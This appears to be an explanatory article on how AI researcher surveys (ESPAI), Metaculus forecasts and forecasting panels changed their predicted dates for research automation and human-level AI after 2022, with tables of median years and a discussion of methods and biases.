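# How survey and crowd forecasts of research automation shifted after 2022

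## Who forecasts the automation of research, and what do they forecast?

Research automation means AI systems doing the work of researchers without human help on the task. The forecasts usually concern AI research, because AI systems that could do it might speed up the development of their successors. Surveys of AI experts on when machines will match people go back at least to 2009. Since 2022, three kinds of forecaster have answered such questions repeatedly: AI researchers who fill in surveys, users of online forecasting platforms, and members of forecasting tournaments and panels, some of whom have long records of accuracy.

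Few questions in surveys and crowd forecasts are directly about research automation. Most are about the automation of all human work, or about when an AI system will pass a fixed list of tests. A published date therefore depends heavily on the wording of the question, and also on how hundreds of answers were combined into one year.

### The forecasters

The longest series of answers from AI researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers contact researchers who published at leading AI venues the year before. For the October 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 18,459 working email addresses from six venues and 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The organisers offered each participant $50 to complete the survey, which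 took about 15 minutes, regardless of whether their forecasts came true.

Each participant sees only a random part of the questionnaire, so the number of answers varies widely by question. In 2023, the main question on human-level machines received 1,714 answers, the question on all occupations received 774, and each narrow task received around 250. The participants know AI but are not professional forecasters, and only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level machines would arrive.

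The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Grace and colleagues could not test this directly, since everyone they invited had already chosen the field, but they did find that industry researchers were only 61% as common among people who replied as among people who did not. The 2024 round probably has the same gap. Its organisers think the sample includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey recruits, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press. This gap matters for forecasts of research automation because staff at these companies tend to work with the newest systems before anyone else.

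Forecasting platforms collect forecasts from whoever chooses to take part, rather than from a selected sample. On Metaculus, the most important platform here, anyone with an account can enter a forecast on any day and revise it later. Users earn points for accuracy once a question resolves, which happens when the event occurs or the deadline passes. The site shows a running median that gives newer forecasts more weight. Readers can therefore date a shift to within weeks, which no annual survey allows, but the group of forecasters changes all the time.

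Tournaments and panels survey known participants. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk, and 15 generalists in existential risk among its participants. Organisers select superforecasters for their high accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments. XPT participants worked in teams, and each team wrote up the arguments behind its forecasts. In 2025 the institute began a second project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public every month. Superforecasters built their records on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and it is an open question whether their skill carries over to technology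 decades ahead.

Some LEAP questions describe scenarios too loosely defined to test cleanly, so panelists predict what the panel itself will say when the date comes. The answers are easy to misread, and after a reader's criticism the institute reworded one result in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the world most resembles a "rapid" progress scenario. This is not a 23% chance of rapid progress, because a panelist who felt sure that about a quarter of colleagues would pick the rapid scenario, and that they would be wrong, would give much the same figure.

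### The questions, from nearest to furthest

The closest match to research automation is a task that ESPAI added in 2023. Given one sentence describing a research question in machine learning, an AI system must, without further human input, run a relevant study and write a paper "of a quality that could be accepted at a leading machine ...". Respondents estimate when this will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could build such a system within a year if it chose to. ESPAI also asks about two easier tasks, replicating a published machine-learning study and fine-tuning an open language model to improve its benchmark score.

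A person still picks the research question in this task, and choosing what to work on is a large part of a researcher's job. The wording also doesn't specify a cost or success rate. The task could therefore become feasible well before any company could do without its researchers. The 2022 questionnaire did not include the task, so there is no answer from before ChatGPT for comparison.

ESPAI asked about the occupation "AI researcher" in 2016 and 2022 as well as in 2023. An occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and respondents are told to "think feasibility, not adoption". If machines did nine-tenths of the work of AI research, research might run several times faster, but the occupation would still not count as fully automatable. Participants skipped this question more often than any other in 2023. According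 to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, 90% answered it, against an average of 96%, perhaps because researchers find their own job hard to judge.

The AI Futures Project, a small group whose members publish their own forecasts and the model behind them, defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, which the group models separately as "research taste". An automated coder could therefore exist while people still directed all the research.

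Outsiders cannot observe what a company would rather give up, so the group uses proxies. One is the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Another is company revenue. The group's preferred proxy in 2026 is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the group's model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. One member estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

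In 2026 the group settled on forecasting what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some members were assuming none. A forecaster who gave dates both before and after the change may therefore have been answering slightly different questions.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is ESPAI's main measure and the one newspapers usually quote. It arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. Because "every task" includes surgery and wiring houses, research automation could come years before HLMI. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is defined by occupations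 instead of tasks. It arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The 2023 answers are inconsistent. They put the AI researcher item later than HLMI, even though HLMI includes it, and put FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI, although the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues, and that respondents reach the FAOL question after considering four specific occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and naming one they expect to be among the last automated. Whatever the cause, a gap this large is a reason to distrust the level of any single ESPAI date. Changes in the answers to one fixed wording are more reliable, although AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the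 questions somewhat in 2023.

Another ESPAI question is about whether technological progress would become more than ten times faster if AI systems did nearly all research and development, so the answers give no date for research automation.

The two Metaculus questions replace definitions with tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once set for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell it from a person
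- score 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The question on the "first general AI system" sets a harder list:

- a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio
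- the assembly of a detailed model car by robot from written instructions
- an average of 90%, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad multiple-choice examination
- 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt

None of these tests involves doing research. A system could pass all of them and be unable to plan an experiment, and AI could take over machine-learning research while no robot could build the car. The Metaculus dates may therefore be too early or too late as a proxy for research automation. Each date depends on when a system passes the hardest test on the list, which also requires someone to run that test. The title of the harder question specifies a system that is "devised, tested, and publicly announced".

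### From many answers to one number

Each answer to an ESPAI timing question consists of three pairs of a probability and a year. Half of the participants receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give the number of years until each. The other half receive fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability for each. In 2023, the fixed-horizon answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while the fixed-probability answers implied the same chance within 17 years. The published figure combines both sets of answers.

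The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, which describes waiting times that start at zero and usually has a long right tail, to each person's three pairs. Because the distribution has only two parameters, shape and scale, the fitted curve normally passes near the three points rather than exactly through them. The analysts then average all the curves year by year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the result the "aggregate forecast", and the headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Platforms and panels mostly use a simpler method, reporting the median of each person's own median year.

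A hypothetical example with three respondents, all answering in 2023, shows how much the methods' results can differ. Each respondent's answers exactly fit a gamma curve of shape 1, so the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is that respondent's median in years.

| Respondent | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 23 years |
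|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years | 75% | 80% |
| Ben | 3 years | 20 years | 66 years | 50% | 55% |
| Chloe | 15 years | 100 years | 332 years | 13% | 15% |
| Average of the three | | | | 46% | 50% |

The middle of the three medians is Ben's, 20 years, which gives 2043. The averaged curve reaches 50% only after 23 years, in 2046.

The difference between the two methods grows when a forecaster changes their mind. If Chloe shortens her median from 100 years to 30, Ben is still in the middle and the group median stays at 2043, but the averaged curve now crosses 50% after about 18 years, in 2041. If she had originally answered "never", the curve would have crossed 50% after 29 years, in 2052, and the group median would still have been 2043. An averaged curve therefore moves when sceptics become less sceptical, but a median may not change at all. A five-year shift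 in ESPAI and a five-year shift on Metaculus are different measurements, even apart from the wording of the questions.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves both require judgement calls. His preferred chart, which the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reproduces, shows the median response and the central half of responses around it. Unlike a single averaged curve, it shows how much respondents disagree.

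### When a date moves

The median year is the year by which a forecaster or group gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. Time remaining is that year minus the date of the forecast. The two can change by quite different amounts. Portfolio reports that the time remaining until HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, between the 2016 and 2024 rounds of ESPAI. The median year moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. The other eight years of the fall are the time that passed between the surveys.

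Neither measure perfectly tracks changes in opinion. If Ben learns nothing by 2026 except that the event has not happened, his curve still puts the median 20 years away, so his median year should move from 2043 to 2046. If he still says 2043, he has in effect become more bullish. But three years without the event should hardly change the median year of someone whose probability is concentrated around 2043. An unchanged date can therefore reflect a real update, and the size of that update depends on the shape of the forecast.

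A group's forecast can also move because its membership changes, even if nobody changes their mind, which is called a composition effect. If Chloe left and a newcomer with Ana's views replaced her, the median of the three would drop from 20 years to 10.

Changes in who is surveyed could affect ESPAI's results, because each round draws on a new year of authors, though some people have answered more than once. The survey also expanded from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023. To test whether the added venues mattered, Grace and colleagues split the 2023 respondents by where they had published. The two groups' forecast dates differed by about a quarter of a year on HLMI, less than half a year on the AI researcher item and about six years on FAOL, all small compared with the changes between rounds. This test does not cover turnover within a venue. But the 2023 invitations went to people who had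 published in 2022, so newcomers drawn to the field by ChatGPT are unlikely to explain that round's results.

Changes in who is forecasting are more likely to affect trends on forecasting platforms, because a striking AI release can attract new users in the same week that it changes existing users' minds. A panel with known members largely avoids this problem while it runs, but any comparison between the XPT and LEAP still has it because their members differ.

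### The releases

The survey dates fall unevenly around the main AI releases. ESPAI's 2022 round closed on 3 August 2022 and the XPT ended that October, so both record opinion from just before ChatGPT. ESPAI's 2023 round followed GPT-4 by about seven months. The fourth ESPAI round took place in December 2024. Its results came out only in September 2026, but the responses predate the agentic coding tools of 2025, which plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Grace and colleagues note that two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and the first government moves towards regulation also came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

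- November 2022: ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot
- March 2023: GPT-4, OpenAI's next large language model
- Late 2024: o1 and o3, OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering
- 2025: Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, both agentic coding tools
- August 2025: GPT-5, from OpenAI
- November 2025 and February 2026: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic
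- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI

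## How far did surveyed AI researchers move?

ESPAI's main question is when machines will outperform human workers at every task (HLMI). AI researchers' median answer moved from 2060 in the summer of 2022 to 2047 in October 2023, and then to 2042 by December 2024. In the six years before the 2022 survey, it had moved by only one year.

| Round | When researchers answered | Respondents | HLMI median year | Years away | FAOL median year | Years away |
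|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 259 on HLMI, 97 on FAOL | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth come from Portfolio. Two of the dates have been published with slightly different values. AI Impacts first published the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. The 2016 date for FAOL, the automation of every occupation, is 2136 in the journal article on the survey and 2138 in the January 2024 preprint.

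For the 2024 round, the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% (2,052) replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake.

The second and third rounds were about fourteen months apart, as were the third and fourth. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in the first interval and 5 years earlier in the second. The date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier and then 18. The slowdown is milder when measured against the time remaining. The wait for HLMI fell by 37% and then by 25%, and the wait for FAOL fell by 35% and then by 20%. One year of each fall is due to the time that passed between rounds.

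The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but only 20 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, because researchers in 2022 gave a date 28 years later than researchers in 2016 had. Only 97 people answered in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so part of the 48-year drop may be a return from an unusually late estimate. The HLMI date was almost the same in 2016 and 2022, so the choice of starting year makes little difference to how far it moved.

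Some forecast dates were later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one. Of the 18 narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare between the two, 15 had moved later and 3 earlier. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey, and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. Those surveyed in 2016 had expected a good deal to happen soon, and much of the shift toward earlier dates after ChatGPT only reversed the shift toward later dates between 2016 and 2022.

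### The AI researcher item

Respondents in 2023 expected AI researchers to be automated earlier than respondents in 2016 had, but they expected surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers to be automated later. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecasts for all four occupations moved earlier, and the forecast for AI researchers moved the most. When Grace and colleagues rank the long-range milestones by the size of that shift, AI researcher comes second, behind full automation of labor (FAOL), which moved 48 years earlier, and ahead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which moved 13 years earlier.

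Grace and colleagues also tested whether the shifts could be due to chance. They used Yuen's test, which compares two averages after removing the most extreme answers at both ends. The trimming is necessary because the analysts enter "never" as 100 million years. They tested only the answers for a 50% chance, from the roughly half of the sample who named a year for each fixed probability.

| Item | Fall in expected wait, 2022 to 2023 (years) | Confidence interval |
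|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Last occupation to be automated | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The shift in the forecast for "AI researcher" is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .0066), but the data are consistent with a shift of anywhere from under a decade to three and a half decades.

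Respondents had placed the automation of AI researchers much further away than that of truck drivers or shop staff, and a more distant date can move by more years. Cutting every expected wait by a third would produce much the same ordering in the table. The table therefore doesn't establish that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed respondents' minds about research more than about driving or selling.

Portfolio's account of the 2024 round gives no date for the AI researcher item, so the published forecasts for that occupation end in October 2023, before the first reasoning models. The further five-year shift in the HLMI forecast is at best an indirect sign of how the AI researcher forecast changed after that.

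### The research tasks

Respondents gave earlier dates for the three machine-learning tasks that ESPAI added in 2023. They gave AI at least an even chance of being able to download and fine-tune an open language model by 2028. Grace and colleagues report a predicted wait of 12 years, to about 2035, for AI to replicate a published machine-learning study, and 19 years, to about 2042, for it to run a study and write the paper.

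These were long waits by the standards of the survey. Respondents put 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years, among them building a payment-processing website from scratch and faking a new song by a particular artist. The six exceptions were:

- replicating a machine-learning study (12 years)
- working out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it (12 years)
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years)
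- running a machine-learning study and writing the paper (19 years)
- proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, including thinking them up (22 years)
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics (27 years)

All of these except the wiring are kinds of research. The answers about which occupation would be automated last were similar. Respondents wrote in their own answers, which analysts then sorted into categories. "Computer and Mathematical" jobs came first with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. AI researchers may have been right that research is unusually hard to automate, since they know what it involves. But people also tend to see the difficulties of their own job more clearly than those of other people's, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

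The date forecast in 2023 for the automation of AI research depends on the survey item. It is 2042 for the paper-writing task, 2047 for HLMI, and later still for the AI researcher item. The paper-writing task seems the most useful of the three because it describes a concrete piece of work that one can picture a system doing.

Without a 2022 figure, that task can't show whether opinion shifted. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the nearest to research is the one about publishable theorems. On Yuen's test, its expected wait grew by an estimated 0.1 years, with an interval from 7.2 years shorter to 7.4 years longer. That estimate is too imprecise to contradict the shift in forecasts about AI researchers, but it doesn't support the idea that researchers had become generally more optimistic about automated discovery. The largest significant change on any repeated task was a six-year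 drop in the expected wait for writing a bestselling novel or story.

### Why 48 years, 13 years and one year?

AI Impacts summarized its results by saying that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks included in both surveys changed far less. Their dates came forward by 1.0 years on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Tested individually with Yuen's test, only seven of the 32 tasks show a statistically significant change, all towards a shorter wait, though chance alone would usually produce only one or two.

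The shifts are much less uneven as a proportion of the time remaining. The expected wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the expected wait for FAOL fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. This would happen if researchers had kept the same idea of how much work remained but raised their estimate of the speed of progress by a little over half, which would shorten any wait by roughly a third. The later data also fit this explanation, since FAOL was forecast to be about four times as far away as HLMI in each of the last three rounds.

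It isn't clear that the narrow tasks fit the same pattern. Their dates moved one year earlier while the calendar advanced a year, so the average wait shortened by about two years. That is a fall of 36% if the average wait in 2022 was between five and six years, but only 20% if it was ten. The organisers also kept every task from 2016 in the questionnaire, even those they thought AI could already do, and a respondent who puts a task one or two years away can't bring it forward by much.

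The shape of the averaged forecast shows why a modest change of opinion can move FAOL by half a century. In 2022 the combined HLMI curve rose from a 10% chance in 2029 to 50% in 2060, which is 40 percentage points in 31 years, or about 1.3 points a year. The FAOL curve took from 2050 to 2164 to cover the same distance, about 0.35 points a year. If respondents' probabilities rise by a given amount, the year in which a curve reaches 50% moves furthest where the curve is flattest:

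- HLMI: 13 years × 1.3 points a year ≈ 17 points
- FAOL: 48 years × 0.35 points a year ≈ 17 points

By this rough estimate, both shifts reflect the same rise in probability. The true rise was probably smaller, since such curves tend to flatten as they climb and the slopes used here are averages. Even so, the 48-year drop for FAOL is not evidence of a bigger change of mind than the 13-year drop for tasks. Headlines that give only the FAOL shift exaggerate how far researchers moved, and those that give only the task shift make it look as if they hardly moved.

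Respondents' accounts of their own fields changed much less than their forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked whether progress in the area where a person had worked longest was faster in the first or the second half of their time there. The share who said the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. We would expect a larger rise after 2022 if researchers had concluded from their own work that AI was speeding up, so they may have reacted to what language models could do rather than to events in their own specialty. However, the typical respondent had been in the area for only five years, and one extra year can't change such a comparison by much.

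Respondents also estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they joined it. Projecting that pace forward without acceleration gives a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years of the direct HLMI forecast than to the 93 years for FAOL. This suggests that the HLMI answers are more consistent with what researchers believe about their own fields, though reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

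### The intelligence explosion answers stayed put

The median ESPAI respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 saw an "about even chance" (41% to 60%) that AI systems doing nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. That answer stayed the same even though respondents brought forward the date of human-level machines by 13 years.

Two other sets of answers were just as steady. In all three rounds, Grace and colleagues list a median 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years. The estimated chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at everything two years after HLMI stayed at 10%. For thirty years after HLMI, it rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and then stayed there.

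Between 2022 and 2023, respondents came to expect HLMI sooner but did not change their view of what would follow. The two results are compatible because the questions about consequences take HLMI as given. Much of the interest in research automation comes from the possibility that automated researchers would accelerate AI progress, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have done little to change the typical AI researcher's view of whether that would happen.

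The stability may be partly an artefact of the answer format. Around 300 people answered each of these questions in 2023. A median inside a band 20 points wide can stay in that band even if many individuals change their answers, and when people give round answers such as 10%, 20% or 80%, the median either jumps or doesn't change.

Another set of answers may help explain why researchers were not more confident. Respondents estimated how much halving each of five inputs would have slowed AI progress over the previous decade. They thought that halving the decline in computing costs would have slowed it most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. Someone who believes this has a reason to expect less from a sudden abundance of artificial researchers, because computing power would still be scarce. The evidence is weak, though, because so many people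 answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question.

### Could the shift be an artefact?

The most obvious weakness is that the forecasts changed with the wording of the question. In 2023, respondents put HLMI 17 or 34 years away depending on the answer format, a larger gap than the 13-year shift that made the news.

This is a serious problem for the date itself, because nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers. The 2047 date is a compromise between two groups whom the organisers assigned at random and who should therefore hold the same views. It is a much smaller problem for the change between surveys, because the gap between the formats appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, always in the same direction, and the analysts give both formats equal weight. A bias that is the same size in two surveys cancels out when one result is subtracted from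 the other. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the wait for HLMI fell by 12.5 years. Grace and colleagues also point out that even the format that produced the longer wait in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with their figure of 37 years for the combined 2022 forecast.

The longest horizon in the fixed-years format is 50 years on most questions but 40 years on HLMI. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the organisers kept it so that the results would be comparable.

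Significance tests can rule out chance, but not differences between the kinds of people who answered in 2022 and 2023. The comparison between old and new venues rules out the most visible change in sampling as an explanation. However, the share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. If the people who dropped out in 2022 had unusual views, the later questions in that round would have missed them. There is no particular reason to think they did, but the venue comparison can't detect it.

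Most invitees never reply, so Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Besides the shortage of industry researchers, they found that women were 66% as likely to respond as the average invitee, people with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These gaps distort the forecasts only if the underrepresented groups think differently about timing. Citation counts and years in the field had no significant effect on HLMI dates, but region did, with people who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else.

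This bias makes the published date too late, but probably not by much. If half of all invitees were in Asia and responded at 84% of the average rate, they would make up 42% of respondents. Correcting for the missing 8 percentage points would make an average date about 0.9 years earlier. This estimate treats people working in Asia and people educated there as the same group, which is only roughly right.

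Researchers' opinions of the survey could matter more than any of these characteristics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. If researchers who share his objection also tend to expect slow progress, the survey is missing some of the latest forecast dates.

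The organisers had tried to prevent this. Their invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and few respondents said they had thought a great deal about the subject beforehand. But the organisers also concede that recipients were increasingly likely to know what the survey was about, because of heavy press coverage of earlier rounds. If dislike of the questions stayed constant, the bias it caused would cancel out between rounds, like the wording effect. Dietterich said he had the same objection to earlier questionnaires, which suggests that the problem wasn't new in 2023. But if the dislike grew as the survey became better known, it would make later rounds look more bullish than the field. The organisers found no large response bias where they looked, but their comparison used public records, which don't show the opinions of people who never answered.

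The 2024 round deserves more caution than the previous one. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and removing people invited by mistake eliminated nearly a quarter of the replies. If earlier rounds included similar people and kept their answers, the cleaner sample could explain part of the five-year shift. Differences in question wording can also produce much larger shifts. However, the 2024 shift is in the same direction as the earlier one for both HLMI and FAOL.

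The checks leave little doubt that AI researchers expected human-level machines sooner in late 2023 than in mid-2022. The HLMI forecast probably moved earlier by about a decade or somewhat more. The forecast for the AI researcher item moved earlier just as clearly, but the data are too imprecise to tell whether it moved by 10 years or 30.

### Researcher surveys since 2024

The publication Cybernews ran a more recent but far smaller poll than the fourth ESPAI round. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, it surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints. One question relevant to research automation was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps create a more capable version of itself, and the new version can continue the process with little human involvement.

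According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 26.2% of respondents said this capability already existed and 21.4% expected it within two years. Another 35% thought it would take between 3 and 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen.

The Cybernews and ESPAI questions are too different to compare, so the Cybernews result doesn't show that timelines collapsed from ESPAI's 2023 date of 2042 for writing a machine-learning paper. Under the Cybernews definition, a system only has to contribute to its successor and keep doing so with reduced human intervention. A respondent could reasonably think that coding agents in 2026 already qualified. ESPAI's paper-writing task and its occupation item both require far more independence from people.

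The sample is also a problem. With 103 respondents, even a random poll would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the 26.2%, and people who contribute preprints are a broader group than authors at six leading venues. The poll is decent evidence that a sizeable minority of researchers now think some form of self-improvement is already happening, but it can't be treated as a fifth point in the ESPAI series.

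The same respondents were cautious about how much further current methods would go. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% said it already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that today's methods were enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary for systems far beyond the best human experts.

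In August 2025, METR collected forecasts of how automated research might affect the pace of AI progress. It asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that effective compute, which combines the quantity of computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that they put the chance between 8% and 20%. This is well below the even chance in ESPAI, but the ESPAI respondents were assuming that AI already did nearly all research and development, while METR's forecasters had to allow for the possibility that by 2029 it would not.

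## How did forecasting platforms move, and when?

In the summer of 2022, AI researchers gave almost the same date for human-level machines as they had in 2016, but Metaculus users were already in the middle of their largest revision. Between spring and October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, their median date for weakly general AI fell from 2042 to 2028, and their date for the first general AI system fell from 2057 to 2040. Both dates moved earlier again by spring 2023. They drifted later in 2025, although benchmark scores were rising quickly, then dropped sharply in the second half of 2026. On 26 October 2026, they were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the first general AI system.

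### The readings since 2020

Metaculus opened the easier question in January 2020 under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* It later changed "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title to "weakly general AI". The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened that August. Anyone who quoted "the Metaculus date for AGI" in the early years could have meant either question, and the two forecasts were once about 15 years apart.

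Most readings since mid-2025 come from saved copies of Metaculus pages, such as the one for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). Earlier readings come mainly from people who quoted the forecasts at the time. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from about spring 2023, also gives the dates from a year before. Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded both dates when that tournament closed. Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) gives rounded waiting times. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), Wiblin's podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), and two copies stored by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, give forecasts for the harder question only.

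| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Forum users |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Forum users |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| April 2022 | 2036 | – | Forum users |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong |
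| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2024 | – | 2032 | *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 | Wiblin |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
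| 29 January 2026 | – | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Small movements between neighbouring rows mean little, because the forecast date for the first general AI system moved by more than two years within a fairly short period. Metaculus pages show how many people have ever entered a forecast, and since that number can only grow, it can be used to put undated copies of a page in order. The date was November 2031 when 1,421 people had forecast. By the time 1,499 had, in February 2025 or earlier, it was April 2030. By August 2025, with 1,741 forecasters, it was July 2032.

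The starting point is just as uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the crowd forecast moving from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten by 2025. On the easier question, the forecast was about 30 years away in early 2020 and 12 years away that August. The size of the shift since 2020 therefore depends on the question and the starting month. Spring 2022 is a safer baseline because both questions have a forecast from then.

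### The fall in 2022

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 years earlier between spring and October 2022, then another two or three years earlier by March 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for the first general AI system moved 17 years earlier in the first period and about 7 in the second. The later moves look more important as a share of the time remaining than in years. The expected wait for the first general AI system halved from 35 years to between 17 and 18, then fell by about another 40%, to ten.

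Part of the 2022 fall reversed an earlier rise. The crowd's forecast date for weakly general AI had moved from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, so the much-discussed April 2022 forecast of 2036 was still later than the August 2020 one. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for the rise, though one forum user wondered whether forecasters had been disappointed that GPT-4 hadn't been announced.

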